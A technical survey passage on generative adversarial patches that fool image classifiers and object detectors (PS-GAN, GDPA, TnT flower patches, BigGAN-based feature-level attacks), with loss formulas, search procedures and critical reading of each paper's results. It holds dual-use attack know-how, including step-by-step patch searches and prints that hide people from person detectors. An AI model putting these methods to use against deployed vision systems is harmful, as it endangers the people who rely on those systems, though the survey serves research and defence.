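$$L_{patch}=\mathbb{E}\,\|G(\delta)-\delta\|_2,\qquad L_{adv}=\mathbb{E}[\log P_F(y\mid\tilde x)]$$

$L_{GAN}$ penalises the generator when the discriminator can distinguish patched photographs from clean ones. $L_{patch}$ keeps the output close to the seed. $L_{adv}$ lowers the probability that the attacked classifier $F$ assigns to the correct label $y$, so the attack is untargeted. The terms conflict, since returning the seed doodle unchanged would reduce $L_{patch}$ to zero but would rarely fool the classifier.

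Liu and colleagues write that the generator receives both the seed and the photograph, but in their formulas and algorithm it receives only the seed. The program then pastes every patch in a batch onto every photograph in the batch. A patch made this way can suit traffic signs in general, but it cannot match the colours or lighting of a particular photograph.

The experiments used patches of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 128 by 128, covering about 1.5% of the area. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues took 20 classes from the German benchmark GTSRB and seeds from QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. From ImageNet they took pictures of monkeys, dining tables, dogs and cats, with apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

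| Patch | Traffic signs (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Unchanged seed | 85.6 | 67.6 |
| PS-GAN, close to the seed | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| PS-GAN, looser limit | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Method of Brown and colleagues | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| LaVAN | 3.1 | 4.7 |

On ImageNet, the unchanged seed lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points, probably because it covered the most important part of the picture. The PS-GAN patches that stayed close to their seeds were weaker than both older attacks. With a looser limit on changes to the seed, PS-GAN matched or slightly beat them, but its patches were visibly distorted. Liu and colleagues conclude that PS-GAN performs best, but the test seems too small to show this. Apart from rounding, every accuracy under attack in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that they tested 64 images, so the difference between 1.5% and 3.1% would be a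 single image.

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed four patches based on a sketch of an aircraft carrier and stuck them on a "Speed Limit 20" sign. They photographed it from distances of 1 to 5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. Since they used only one sign, the result provides little evidence of how well the method works on others.

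Once trained, PS-GAN produced a patch in about 0.11 seconds, while the two older methods took between 61 and 82 seconds. Liu and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier only during training.

### Learning where to put the patch

PS-GAN positions its patch using a heatmap that does not depend on the patch's content. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, trained one generator, GDPA, to produce the content and position together. Its encoder turns the photograph into a list of features, which one output layer converts into the patch's pixels and another into the two coordinates of its position.

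The attacker can train the coordinates with gradients only if a small change in position causes a small change in the loss. Ordinary pasting rounds the position to whole pixels, so moving the patch from 40.0 to 40.3 changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Li and Ji therefore move the patch by bilinear interpolation, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixels around it.

Take one row of a mask with the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A shift of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives each position three quarters of its own old value and one quarter of its left neighbour's:

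$$0,\;0.75,\;1,\;0.25,\;0$$

As the shift grows, the second value falls and the fourth rises at a steady rate. The classifier's gradient with respect to these pixels therefore shows whether moving further right would help the attack, and backpropagation passes this information to the layer that outputs the coordinates.

A tanh function keeps each coordinate inside the image:

$$l=\tanh\big(G_L(G_E(x))/\beta\big)$$

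$G_E$ is the encoder, $G_L$ is the location layer, and $l$ runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the function reaches its limits. When $\beta$ was 100 or 500, the patches got stuck in the corners and at most 21% of attacks on face images succeeded, compared with 88.4% when $\beta$ was 3,000.

Li and Ji compared GDPA with LaVAN and with the Rectangular Occlusion Attack (ROA) of Wu and colleagues. ROA first slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the most damaging position and then optimises the pixels there. The table shows attack success rates in percent for patches that cover 2% of the image.

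| Attack | Traffic signs, untargeted | Faces, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 58.7 | 42.7 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| ROA, exhaustive search | 63.0 | 64.5 | 95.3 | 89.6 |
| GDPA, random position | 59.4 | 58.8 | 93.5 | 87.0 |
| GDPA, learned position | 64.1 | 76.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |

GDPA has the highest rate in every column when it chooses the patch's position, but with random positions it falls behind ROA in all of them. The iterative attacks had only 50 steps each, whereas Karmon and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 rounds for single-image LaVAN patches, so a longer search might close the gap.

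A single fixed position can give most of the benefit of choosing one for each photograph. Li and Ji also trained the generator for 25 fixed positions on the face images, and the best one, near the eyes, reached 73.9%. Learned positions added 2.5 points, or about 12 of the 470 test faces. The photographs were cropped to the face, so the eyes are always in roughly the same place. Choosing the position for each image may matter more when the object's location varies between photographs.

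GDPA took 2.76 seconds to attack all 470 faces. The two versions of ROA took 129 and 249 seconds.

This speed is useful in adversarial training, where the defender needs fresh attacks because the classifier keeps changing. Li and Ji trained the generator $G$ and the classifier $T$ in turns:

$$\min_T\max_G\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{CE}(T,x^{adv},y)\big]$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and $x^{adv}$ is the patched image. The generator searches for the classifier's weakest region, and the classifier then trains on patches placed there. On ImageNet, the resulting classifier kept 56.9% accuracy against 2% LaVAN patches. A classifier with ordinary training kept 0.7%, and one that Li and Ji trained on ROA patches kept 53.7%. The resulting classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.6% to 62.2%.

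These figures come from one attack, and a stronger one could lower them. PatchCleanser with ResNet certifies 53.0% of images against any patch covering 2% of the image and classifies more than 81% of clean images correctly. The underlying classifiers differ, but the comparison does not favour adversarial training.

GDPA has no term that rewards a natural appearance. Its patches for faces resembled eyes, noses and mouths and were placed close to the real ones. On ImageNet, Li and Ji saw recognisable content only in the targeted patches.

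### Matching a single photograph

In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), Bai, Luo and Zhao wanted patches that blend into the background. They trained a new set of generators on each photograph alone, instead of one generator for many images.

Grad-CAM again chooses the place. The first generator turns noise into a small, coarse patch. The next one takes an enlarged copy of it, with new noise, and adds detail, and the process continues up to a final size of 40 by 40 pixels. At every scale, a discriminator compares the patched photograph with the original. The objective at each scale is

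$$L=L_{adv}+\alpha L_{GAN}+\beta L_{rec}+\gamma L_{tv}$$

$L_{adv}$ rewards misclassification, and $L_{GAN}$ rewards patches that the discriminator cannot detect. $L_{rec}$ keeps the output close to a reference patch, apparently the part of the photograph it replaces, and $L_{tv}$ is the total-variation penalty. Pixels can still change by up to about 200 of 255 levels, so these patches are not faint perturbations.

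Bai and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs and generated 1,000 patches for each. On Inception-v3, the model they trained against, 99.58% of the patches caused an error, although each covered less than 2% of the image. PS-GAN patches reached 88.01%, and the universal patch of Brown and colleagues reached 56.94%. The comparison with the universal patch is uneven because Bai and colleagues optimised their patches for the photographs they tested.

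Bai and colleagues' results on other models are harder to interpret. GoogLeNet misclassified 97.2% to 99.5% of images under all four attacks they compared, including the patch of Brown and colleagues, which had done far worse on Inception-v3. Error rates for the new method also barely varied between classes as different as zebras and lakesides (99.19% to 99.36%). Bai and colleagues count every misclassification as a success and do not report how often GoogLeNet was wrong without a patch. If it also misclassified most of the clean photographs, perhaps because of a preprocessing mistake, the results would look much the same.

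An online survey with 102 answer sheets also tested whether people could see the patches. Participants marked every image in which they noticed a synthetic patch.

| Image | Marked as having a patch (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 12.15 |
| Patch of Bai and colleagues | 36.96 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90 |
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | 93.63 |

Participants noticed the new patches far less often than the others, but still reported them about three times as often as they reported patches in unaltered photographs. People who were not looking for patches would presumably notice fewer. Participants spotted the PS-GAN patches almost as often as the toaster-style ones, though this may understate how well PS-GAN patches escape notice on traffic signs, where a scrawl is less surprising.

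In a second survey, participants ranked four versions of each picture by how natural they looked, with 4 for the most natural and 1 for the least. Unaltered photographs averaged 3.55 and the new patches 3.08. A version that always came second would score 3, so the result shows that participants found these patches more natural than the other two kinds, but it is weak evidence of how natural they looked in absolute terms.

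For a physical test, Bai and colleagues trained a patch for each of five street signs and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In 75 photographs taken from different angles and distances, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 45.3%. A targeted version made it predict "pole" in 34.7% of the photographs.

### Random positions on vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square blocks, often 16 by 16 pixels, before processing it. Early patch attacks on these networks replaced whole blocks exactly. Gu and colleagues found that shifting such a patch by one pixel sharply reduced its success, and nobody can place a printed sticker that precisely. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) therefore trains a generator to make patches that work anywhere in the image.

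The generator has five convolutional layers and turns random noise into a patch. The program pastes the patch at a random position in each training photograph and trains the generator to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen class. The attacked classifier, which Shao calls the "discriminator", has fixed weights and does not test whether the patch looks real. The method is therefore not a GAN in the usual sense, and nothing in it rewards a natural appearance.

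| Patch size | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 4.6% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 × 80 | 12.8% | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

The last three columns give targeted success rates in percent. ViT-L is a larger version of ViT-B, and Swin is a transformer whose processing windows shift from layer to layer. Fooling the ViT models takes much larger patches than the 2% that was enough for GDPA, but GDPA makes a new patch for every photograph, while Shao's patch is universal.

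Random placement during training may explain why the patches still work when moved, though Shao credits the generator. Karmon and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to one-pixel shifts in a convolutional network. By varying the position during optimisation, they made pixel-optimised patches that still worked when moved. Shao did not test pixel optimisation with random placement on the same transformers, so the experiments cannot show whether the generator contributed anything.

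The patches seem to depend more on texture than on colour. Adding a constant to some colour channels changed the success rate on ViT-B/16 by less than one point. Shao also printed patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors. Shao shows successful examples from different angles but gives no success rate for these tests.

### A "black-box" generator that needs the victim's output

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, returned to seed patches and aimed for targeted, realistic and black-box attacks at once. Their U-Net generator receives a seed $\delta$, and Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 chooses the position. They call the method a conditional GAN, but it has no discriminator. The three losses are

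$$L_{adv}=-\log P(\hat y\mid x_{adv}),\quad L_{patch}=\|G(\delta)-\delta\|_2,\quad L_{perc}=\|\phi(G(\delta))-\phi(\delta)\|_2$$

$L_{adv}$ pushes the prediction towards the target class. $L_{patch}$ keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's. $L_{perc}$ keeps the patch's features $\phi$, computed by a fixed VGG16, close to the seed's, so that the patch keeps the seed's textures and shapes even where individual pixels change.

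Kazoom and colleagues report success rates of at least 99.59% on six ImageNet models with 64 by 64 pixel patches at the Grad-CAM position. With 32 by 32 pixel patches, the rate was above 95% on five of the models and 33.39% on the other. On ResNet-50, the smaller patch succeeded on 97.75% of images at the Grad-CAM position but on less than 5% in the centre or at random positions.

The black-box claim does not match the training procedure. $L_{adv}$ uses the probability that the attacked model gives to the target class, and the algorithm updates the generator with the gradient of this loss. Computing that gradient exactly requires the attacked model's weights. An attacker could instead estimate it by querying the model for its probabilities a very large number of times, but Kazoom and colleagues describe no such method and report no query count. Their separate ResNet-50 removes the need for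 the attacked model's gradients only when choosing the patch's position, so the attack as described is white-box during training.

The success figures also raise doubts. Kazoom and colleagues define success in one place as reaching the target class and in another as causing any error. In an experiment that removed individual losses, $L_{adv}$ alone gave 73.84% success, adding either similarity loss gave about 75%, and adding both gave 99.99%. Neither similarity loss rewards misclassification, so it is unclear why adding both helps so much. The same experiment lists 99.89% success for central placement, while the main results list 79.89% for what appears to be the same model and patch size.

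They count a patch as realistic if at least 8 of 10 people say it blends naturally into the scene, but they do not report how many patches passed.

### What training a generator gains and costs

| Method | Patch made for | Goal | Access to the attacked model | Patch area | Test of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PS-GAN | Each seed, positioned per image | Untargeted | Gradients during training | 1.5% | Examples only |
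| Li and Ji, GDPA | Each image | Both | Gradients during training | 1–10% | None |
| Bai and colleagues | Each image, with new training | Mostly untargeted | Gradients during training | Under 2% | Two surveys |
| Shao | All images | Targeted | Gradients during training | 4.6–12.8% | None |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Each seed, positioned per image | Targeted | Described as black-box, but the loss needs the victim's output | 2.0% and 8.2% | Ten raters, no totals reported |

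A generator saves time when the attacker needs many different patches. Li and Ji trained theirs for ImageNet on 10,000 photographs for 30 rounds, so it processed 300,000 patched images. An iterative attack with 50 steps per photograph processes the same number after 6,000 photographs. For more photographs than that, the generator takes less computation, ignoring the computation needed to run it. It doesn't save time on a single universal sticker, since Pintor and colleagues used the same number of gradient computations for one of their patches, and on smaller networks. The published timings leave out training, which took Kazoom and colleagues up to 24 hours per run on one graphics card.

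A generator can fit a patch to its surroundings only if it receives the photograph or trains on it. GDPA and the method of Bai and colleagues both meet this condition, but only Bai and colleagues tested the result with viewers and reported the figures.

The attacker also has to choose a classifier, and training fits the generator to it. Shao's patches for Swin look very different from those for the ViT models, and he links this difference to the patches' poor transfer between models. An attacker who wants to optimise for a different classifier has to retrain the generator.

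It is difficult to train a network to produce patches that both look natural and attack strongly. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, trained a GAN on flower photographs while optimising its patches to make the object detector YOLOv3 miss nearby objects. One training schedule produced patches that looked like flowers, but they hid fewer objects than the patches from another schedule, which no longer looked like flowers.

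They also made universal patches and tested them on 45 images. The detector's average precision for people, which measures how completely and correctly it finds them, was 80.3% without a patch, 46.0% with the jointly trained patch and 28.4% with a pixel-optimised one. A plain black square lowered it to 55.2%, so most of the jointly trained patch's effect may have come from covering part of the scene. Pavlitskaya and colleagues got more realistic patches when they left a pretrained generator unchanged and searched only its inputs.

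## Patches found inside a pretrained GAN

Latent search, which Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried, adjusts only the input of a pretrained generator:

$$\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[J(A(G(z),x,l,t),\hat y)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the latent vector and $G$ is the fixed generator. The average is over photographs, transformations and locations, as in the 2017 method. The search only considers images the generator can produce, so with a GAN trained on flowers, it compares different images of flowers and never tries noise.

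The classifier's pixel gradient passes back through the generator to the latent vector:

$$\nabla_z J=\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_p J$$

The matrix $\partial G/\partial z$ shows how each pixel of the patch $p$ changes when each latent number changes slightly. A pattern of pixel changes that no small change in $z$ can produce contributes nothing to the product.

The four-pixel example from the discussion of noise shows the effect. The classifier's weights were 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, and the best patch was striped, with a score of 0.9. Suppose a generator has only two latent numbers, one for the patch's overall brightness and one for how fast it brightens from left to right. The weights add up to zero, so the gradient for overall brightness is zero. The gradient for the slope is −0.3 + 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.3, so the search makes the patch fade to black on the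 right. This generator cannot produce stripes, and its best patch, 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, scores 0.43, less than half the striped patch's score.

Every picture a fixed generator can produce is also an arrangement of pixels, so the strongest generated patch cannot be stronger than the strongest possible pixel-optimised patch of the same size. If generated patches do better in an experiment, the pixel search did not find the best patch. This can easily happen, because a gradient search finds good solutions but not necessarily the best one, and a generator may help the search avoid some of the poor ones.

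### TnT: universal flower patches

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues chose flowers for their patches because a flower on a T-shirt or a street sign arouses little suspicion. They collected 945 unlabelled flower pictures from Google Images and trained a small GAN on them. Its latent vector has 128 numbers, while a patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values.

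The search for a universal patch, which they call a TnT, works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector and generate a flower.
2. Remove the background, so that only the flower covers part of the photograph.
3. Paste the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs.
4. Compute the loss for the target class minus a multiple of the loss for the correct class, and move every latent number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the result. Repeat this 20 times.
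5. If the flower fools the model on enough photographs in the batch, test it on a validation set and keep it if it succeeds there too. Otherwise, start again with a new random vector.

Twenty steps of 0.01 move each latent number by at most 0.2, and these numbers are drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each search therefore stays close to its first flower, and the restarts probably contribute much to finding an effective patch. In the algorithm as printed, the update comes after the loop has ended, just before the program draws a new vector, so it would have no effect. This is presumably a misprint, because Doan and colleagues describe the update as the core of the method.

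Each patch was found using 100 ImageNet photographs and then tested on all 50,000 images in the validation set. The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image.

| Target class | Model | Success on the 100 photographs (%) | Success on 50,000 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96 | 94.1 |
| Artichoke | Inception-v3 | 94 | 94.5 |
| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96 | 94.2 |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97 | 95.1 |

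The rates barely fall on new photographs, which is strong evidence that the patches are universal. They also work away from the corner. At nine positions, the conch patch succeeded on 91.8% to 96.5% of the 50,000 photographs.

Three of the four target classes in the table are plants, although Doan and colleagues say they chose the classes at random. Plants make up a small share of ImageNet's classes. A flower generator can probably draw something close to an artichoke, which is a flower bud, more easily than something a network classifies as a toaster, and the loss doesn't penalise a patch for resembling its target. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well flower patches work for an arbitrary class.

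An ordinary flower is not enough to cause these errors. Doan and colleagues pasted 256 random flowers, each covering about 20% of the picture, into 1,000 photographs. The error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.5%, compared with 24.9% for plain coloured patches. These rates include all misclassifications, so the rate for one chosen class would be lower. The control did not include pictures of objects that resemble the target.

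In a survey of 250 people, each participant saw nine patches and marked the ones that looked natural. The flower patches received 90.0% of the possible votes, patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues 12.0%, and LaVAN patches 0.4%. In a second survey of 250 people, the flower patches scored 89.6% and real photographs of flowers 97.2%. Participants judged the patches outside any scene. The results show that people accept the flower patches as pictures of flowers, but a flower covering a tenth of a traffic scene could still look out of place.

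The flower patches become much less effective when they cover less than about 10% of the image. To get smaller patches, Doan and colleagues let the attack change the generator's weights as well, which turns the method into a trained patch generator. With patches covering 2% of the image, this version made Inception-v3 output the target class in 98.1% of cases, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN, but its patches no longer looked natural.

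### When the pixel search fails

Doan and colleagues also attacked two networks that other researchers had trained to resist patches. Both networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. All the patches were 11 by 11 pixels, about 12% of each image's area. The table gives the networks' accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | Defence against Occlusion Attacks (%) | Training on patches with optimised positions (%) |
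|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.4 |
| Pixel-optimised patch from the defence's own code | 80.4 | 72.2 |
| LaVAN | 84.6 | 78.4 |
| Flower patch | 13.8 | 11.0 |

Doan and colleagues attribute the difference to the flowers' use of natural features, which training on noisy patches does not protect. But a pixel attack could have produced the same flowers, so both pixel searches missed patches within those 121 pixels that reduce accuracy to 14%. The defences may have made pixel gradients less useful without removing the underlying weakness, while the flower search could restart from new random flowers until one worked. A pixel attack with many starting images would be a fairer comparison, but Doan and colleagues do not report one.

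### Hiding people from detectors

Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used latent search to make T-shirt prints that hide the wearer from a person detector. One of their generators was BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that generates images of a chosen class. They set the class to "dog" and adjusted the 120 numbers of the latent vector to minimise a loss that includes the highest "person" score among the detections in each photograph and the total-variation penalty.

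During its training, a GAN sees latent numbers close to zero. A vector far from zero may produce a picture that looks like nothing in particular, so Hu and colleagues clip each number after every step:

$$z_i\leftarrow\min(\max(z_i,-\tau),\tau)$$

Raising $\tau$ makes the attack stronger but the patch less realistic. The default limit of 50 is extremely loose, because numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution almost never exceed 4. The patches in those runs probably looked dog-like more because of BigGAN's class setting than because of the limit.

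The table gives each detector's average precision on the INRIA collection of photographs of people. Hu and colleagues treated the detections on unpatched photographs as correct, so the score without a patch is 100%.

| Detector | Dog patch made for this detector | Pixel-optimised patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 75.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.9 | 22.5 | 73.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.0 | 8.7 | 78.9 |
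| YOLOv4 | 22.6 | 12.9 | 76.7 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7 | 3.3 | 75.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5 | 39.4 | 73.0 |

One pixel-optimised patch, which other researchers had made for a YOLO detector, was stronger on each of the six detectors than the patches Hu and colleagues had made for that detector. Making patches look natural weakened the attack on these detectors, as we would expect from the four-pixel example.

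### Changing BigGAN from the inside

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used a generator for a different reason. They wanted patches that a person could describe in words, because people might learn something about the classifier from the description. They call these attacks feature-level and compare them to the eyespots on a butterfly's wings, which startle many kinds of predators against many backgrounds.

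BigGAN builds a picture in stages. Each block of layers turns a coarse grid of numbers into a finer one, and the last grid becomes the image. Casper and colleagues optimised a change $\delta$ to the output of one of these internal blocks, and found that small changes to the generator's inputs also helped. An internal grid holds many more numbers than the latent vector, so the search has more freedom. But the altered grid may be one that no latent vector would produce, and the image can then look unlike anything BigGAN normally generates.

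Three attacks use the altered generator. In the main one, BigGAN draws a square patch, which the program pastes into ordinary photographs at random positions. In a "region" attack, the program replaces one column of an internal grid while BigGAN draws a whole scene, which changes part of that scene. The third starts with a region attack, cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and uses that shape as a patch elsewhere. The square patches, which covered 1/16 of the image, generally worked best.

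The basic objective is the usual average over random photographs, transformations and locations, with an added penalty:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{CE}(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\hat y)\big]+L_{reg}$$

$C$ is the attacked classifier, and $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss for the target class $\hat y$. For patches, the random transformations included blur, noise, rotation, and changes of colour and perspective. In the simplest attacks, the penalty $L_{reg}$ contains only total variation.

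### The disguise terms

A patch with a recognisable picture of the target class would teach an observer nothing. If a picture of a fly makes a model report "fly", the model is working as intended. Casper and colleagues therefore added three terms that push the patch to resemble some other class. If $p$ is the patch, enlarged to the size of a normal image, the penalty becomes

$$L_{reg}=\lambda_1 TV(p)+\lambda_2 L_{fake}(D(p))+\lambda_3 H(C'(p))-\lambda_4 L_{CE}(C'(p),\hat y)$$

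$D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, and $L_{fake}$ is large when $D$ classifies the patch as artificial. $C'$ is a second classifier that is given only the patch. $H$ is the entropy of its prediction, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes. The last term has a minus sign, so the penalty falls as $C'$ assigns less probability to the target class.

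Neither the entropy term nor the cross-entropy term is enough alone. Suppose $C'$ has only three classes and the target is "fly". A vague patch that gets a third of the probability for each class has an entropy of 1.10. A clear picture of a fly, with 90% for "fly" and 5% for each of the others, has an entropy of only 0.39, so the entropy term rewards it. But its cross-entropy for "fly" is only 0.11, so the cross-entropy term gives it almost no reward. A clear picture of a crane, with 90% for "crane" and 5% for "fly", has the same low entropy and a cross-entropy of 3.0, so both terms reward it. The attacker does not choose which class the patch is disguised as, and the optimisation may settle on any class that works.

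For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and found that these made the patches easier to interpret. This is consistent with such networks having clearer pixel gradients.

The disguises are imperfect. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the attacked network classifies it as a crane at full size, but its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch hides the crane's fine details and leaves the coarser pufferfish pattern more prominent, so the attack may exploit differences in how the network treats large and small objects. They also point out that observers find traces of the target more easily if they know what it is.

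### Seven versions compared

To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues tested seven versions of it on a ResNet-50. The full version used BigGAN and all three disguise terms. Three others each left out one disguise term, and a fifth kept BigGAN but dropped all three. The last two optimised pixels without a generator, one with the disguise terms and one without. They labelled the last one "Brown et al. '17".

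For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that were disguised, meaning that the network did not classify the patch on its own as the target class. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the network's confidence in the target class.

The plain pixel-optimised patches were the least effective of the seven versions at attacking the network and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Among the other versions, stronger attacks sometimes came with worse disguises. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave a mean target confidence of only 0.0024.

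This is the best evidence that a generator can make patches stronger as well as clearer, since the seven versions share the same network, patch size and transformations. The pixel-optimised baseline differs from the 2017 method because Casper and colleagues kept the total-variation penalty and started each patch from a BigGAN picture. Both choices make the comparison with the other versions more direct, but either could have made the pixel search less effective.

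Selecting patches by the disguise test may also have weakened the pixel-optimised baseline. Karmon and colleagues thought that Brown and colleagues' patches somewhat resembled their target class. If the strongest pixel-optimised patches tend to look like the target, the test removed them. The BigGAN version without disguise terms faced the same test, so this can explain the weak baseline only if the strength of pixel-optimised patches depends more on resembling the target than that of BigGAN patches does.

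The result also conflicts with the detector experiments, in which a pixel-optimised patch beat every generated one. The tasks differ, as do the limits on the generator, because Hu and colleagues searched only its inputs. Their pixel-optimised patch may also have been stronger than the ablation's baseline because other researchers had tuned it for its own sake. Since the best pixel-optimised patch cannot be weaker than the best generated one, the ablation shows that BigGAN made strong patches easier to find under one training procedure.

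Casper and colleagues used an Inception-v3 classifier, not human participants, to estimate how realistic the patches looked. They measured its confidence in the class it assigned to each patch alone. The full version and the version without the discriminator did best on this measure, so the discriminator seems to have contributed little. They judged by eye that the full version was best disguised. Some pixel-optimised patches still faintly showed the BigGAN picture they had started from, but with finer patterns and less coherent objects.

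### Printing, transfer and adversarial training

For a physical test, Casper and colleagues made 100 more disguised patches, printed the 10 with the highest target confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a backpack, a banana and a pair of jeans. The network classified every object correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

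The mean confidence of 0.312 over 90 photographs does not show how often the patches succeeded. A patch that got 94% confidence in a third of the photographs and zero in the rest would have about the same mean. With that mean, at most 56 of the photographs could have reached 50% confidence. Casper and colleagues note that printing reduced the patches' average effect by less than half. But these were the best 10 of 100 patches, so a typical patch would presumably do worse.

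They also trained patches on a group of seven networks and tested them on a ResNet-50 outside the group. Many patches failed, though a "sizable fraction" gave the target a mean confidence above 0.1. The published examples are the best five of 64. Two of the seven training networks were adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with the same design as the network under attack, which helped the patches achieve even this modest transfer.

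Adversarial training reduced the effect of the attacks. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, Casper and colleagues prepared 1,024 images, half of them with adversarial changes, and trained the network to tell the two classes apart. For patches, accuracy rose by 38 to 69 percentage points, with an average of 60. These figures may refer only to the altered images, because the gain over all the images could not have exceeded 50 points if the network had classified the unaltered half correctly from the start. Choosing between two known classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and Casper and colleagues do not report making new patches against the retrained network.

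### A traffic light beside a bee

The two kinds of attack produce different patches for making ResNet-50 mistake a bee for a fly. The pixel-optimised patch has fine patterns and no clear objects, while the generated patches show coloured circles. These circles suggest that the network classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly.

The explanation could easily be wrong. A generated patch may contain weak patterns that nobody notices, and these could fool the classifier while the circles have no effect. The circles could also come from BigGAN rather than the classifier, the ambiguity that Olah and colleagues described.

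Casper and colleagues tested such explanations with copy/paste attacks. An experimenter looks at the generated patches, chooses a real object with the same describable features, and pastes an ordinary photograph of it into another photograph. The object shares these features with the patches but is unlikely to share any hidden pattern, so if the network makes the predicted mistake, the visible features probably contributed to it.

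The researchers chose a traffic light to paste into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. In another test, patches generated to make the network classify Indian elephants as African elephants contained a lot of blue, and pasting in a blue object caused the same error.

Casper and colleagues selected these examples heavily. For each attack, they tried up to 10 natural objects, then showed the 6 photographs out of 50 in which confidence in the target had risen most. The network had also been unsure about the bee to begin with. The test shows that a traffic light can cause this mistake, but not how often it does. They also did not try 10 objects chosen without looking at the patches, which would have shown how much the patches helped. The group later acknowledged that a fourth attack,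 meant to make the network mistake traffic lights for flies, did not cause targeted errors.

Even a successful test would not fully explain why a traffic light changes the prediction from "bee" to "fly". The traffic light could raise the fly logit or lower the bee logit, and either change could make the fly logit the larger of the two. Only raising the fly logit would mean that the network associates traffic lights with flies.

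The patch's dependence on the bee photographs may be an advantage over feature visualisation. Casper and colleagues also produced images that maximise the logit for one class, with no photograph in the background. The fly images contained little resembling a traffic light, and the African elephant images were no bluer than the Indian elephant ones. Such images show what is typical of a class, whereas a patch optimised on photographs of bees can show what separates a fly from a bee. The two may be quite different when classes share most of their features.

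### Automating the copy/paste test

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the step in which a person looks at the patches and thinks of an object. Their program, SNAFUE, searches about a quarter of a million natural images for ones that the network represents similarly to the generated patches.

1. For a pair of classes, it makes 30 generated patches with BigGAN and keeps the 10 strongest.
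2. It passes these patches and all the natural images through the attacked network, a ResNet-18, and records the averaged features $u$ that feed its final layer.
3. It compares each natural image with each patch by cosine similarity, $\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which is high when the same features are active in the same proportions. Features that vary widely between the 10 patches count for less.
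4. It takes the 300 most similar natural images, leaving out any for which the network lists the target class among its top 10 predictions.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs and keeps the 10 that raise the target's confidence most.

The pasted images measured 100 by 100 pixels in pictures of 256 by 256, which is about 15% of the area and more than twice the share that the 2021 patches covered.

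The program found working attacks for all nine earlier copy/paste examples on ImageNet, three each from Carter and colleagues, from Hernandez and colleagues, and from the 2021 experiments. In most cases, the features it found were also similar to those in the earlier examples. Casper and colleagues then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. Many of the results are easy to describe. The network classifies a photograph of an envelope as a carton when a cat is pasted in, and a bicycle built for two as a tricycle when a young child is pasted in. These two results may reflect biases in the training photographs. Others, such as red and orange cars classified as fiddler crabs, are harder to trace to the data.

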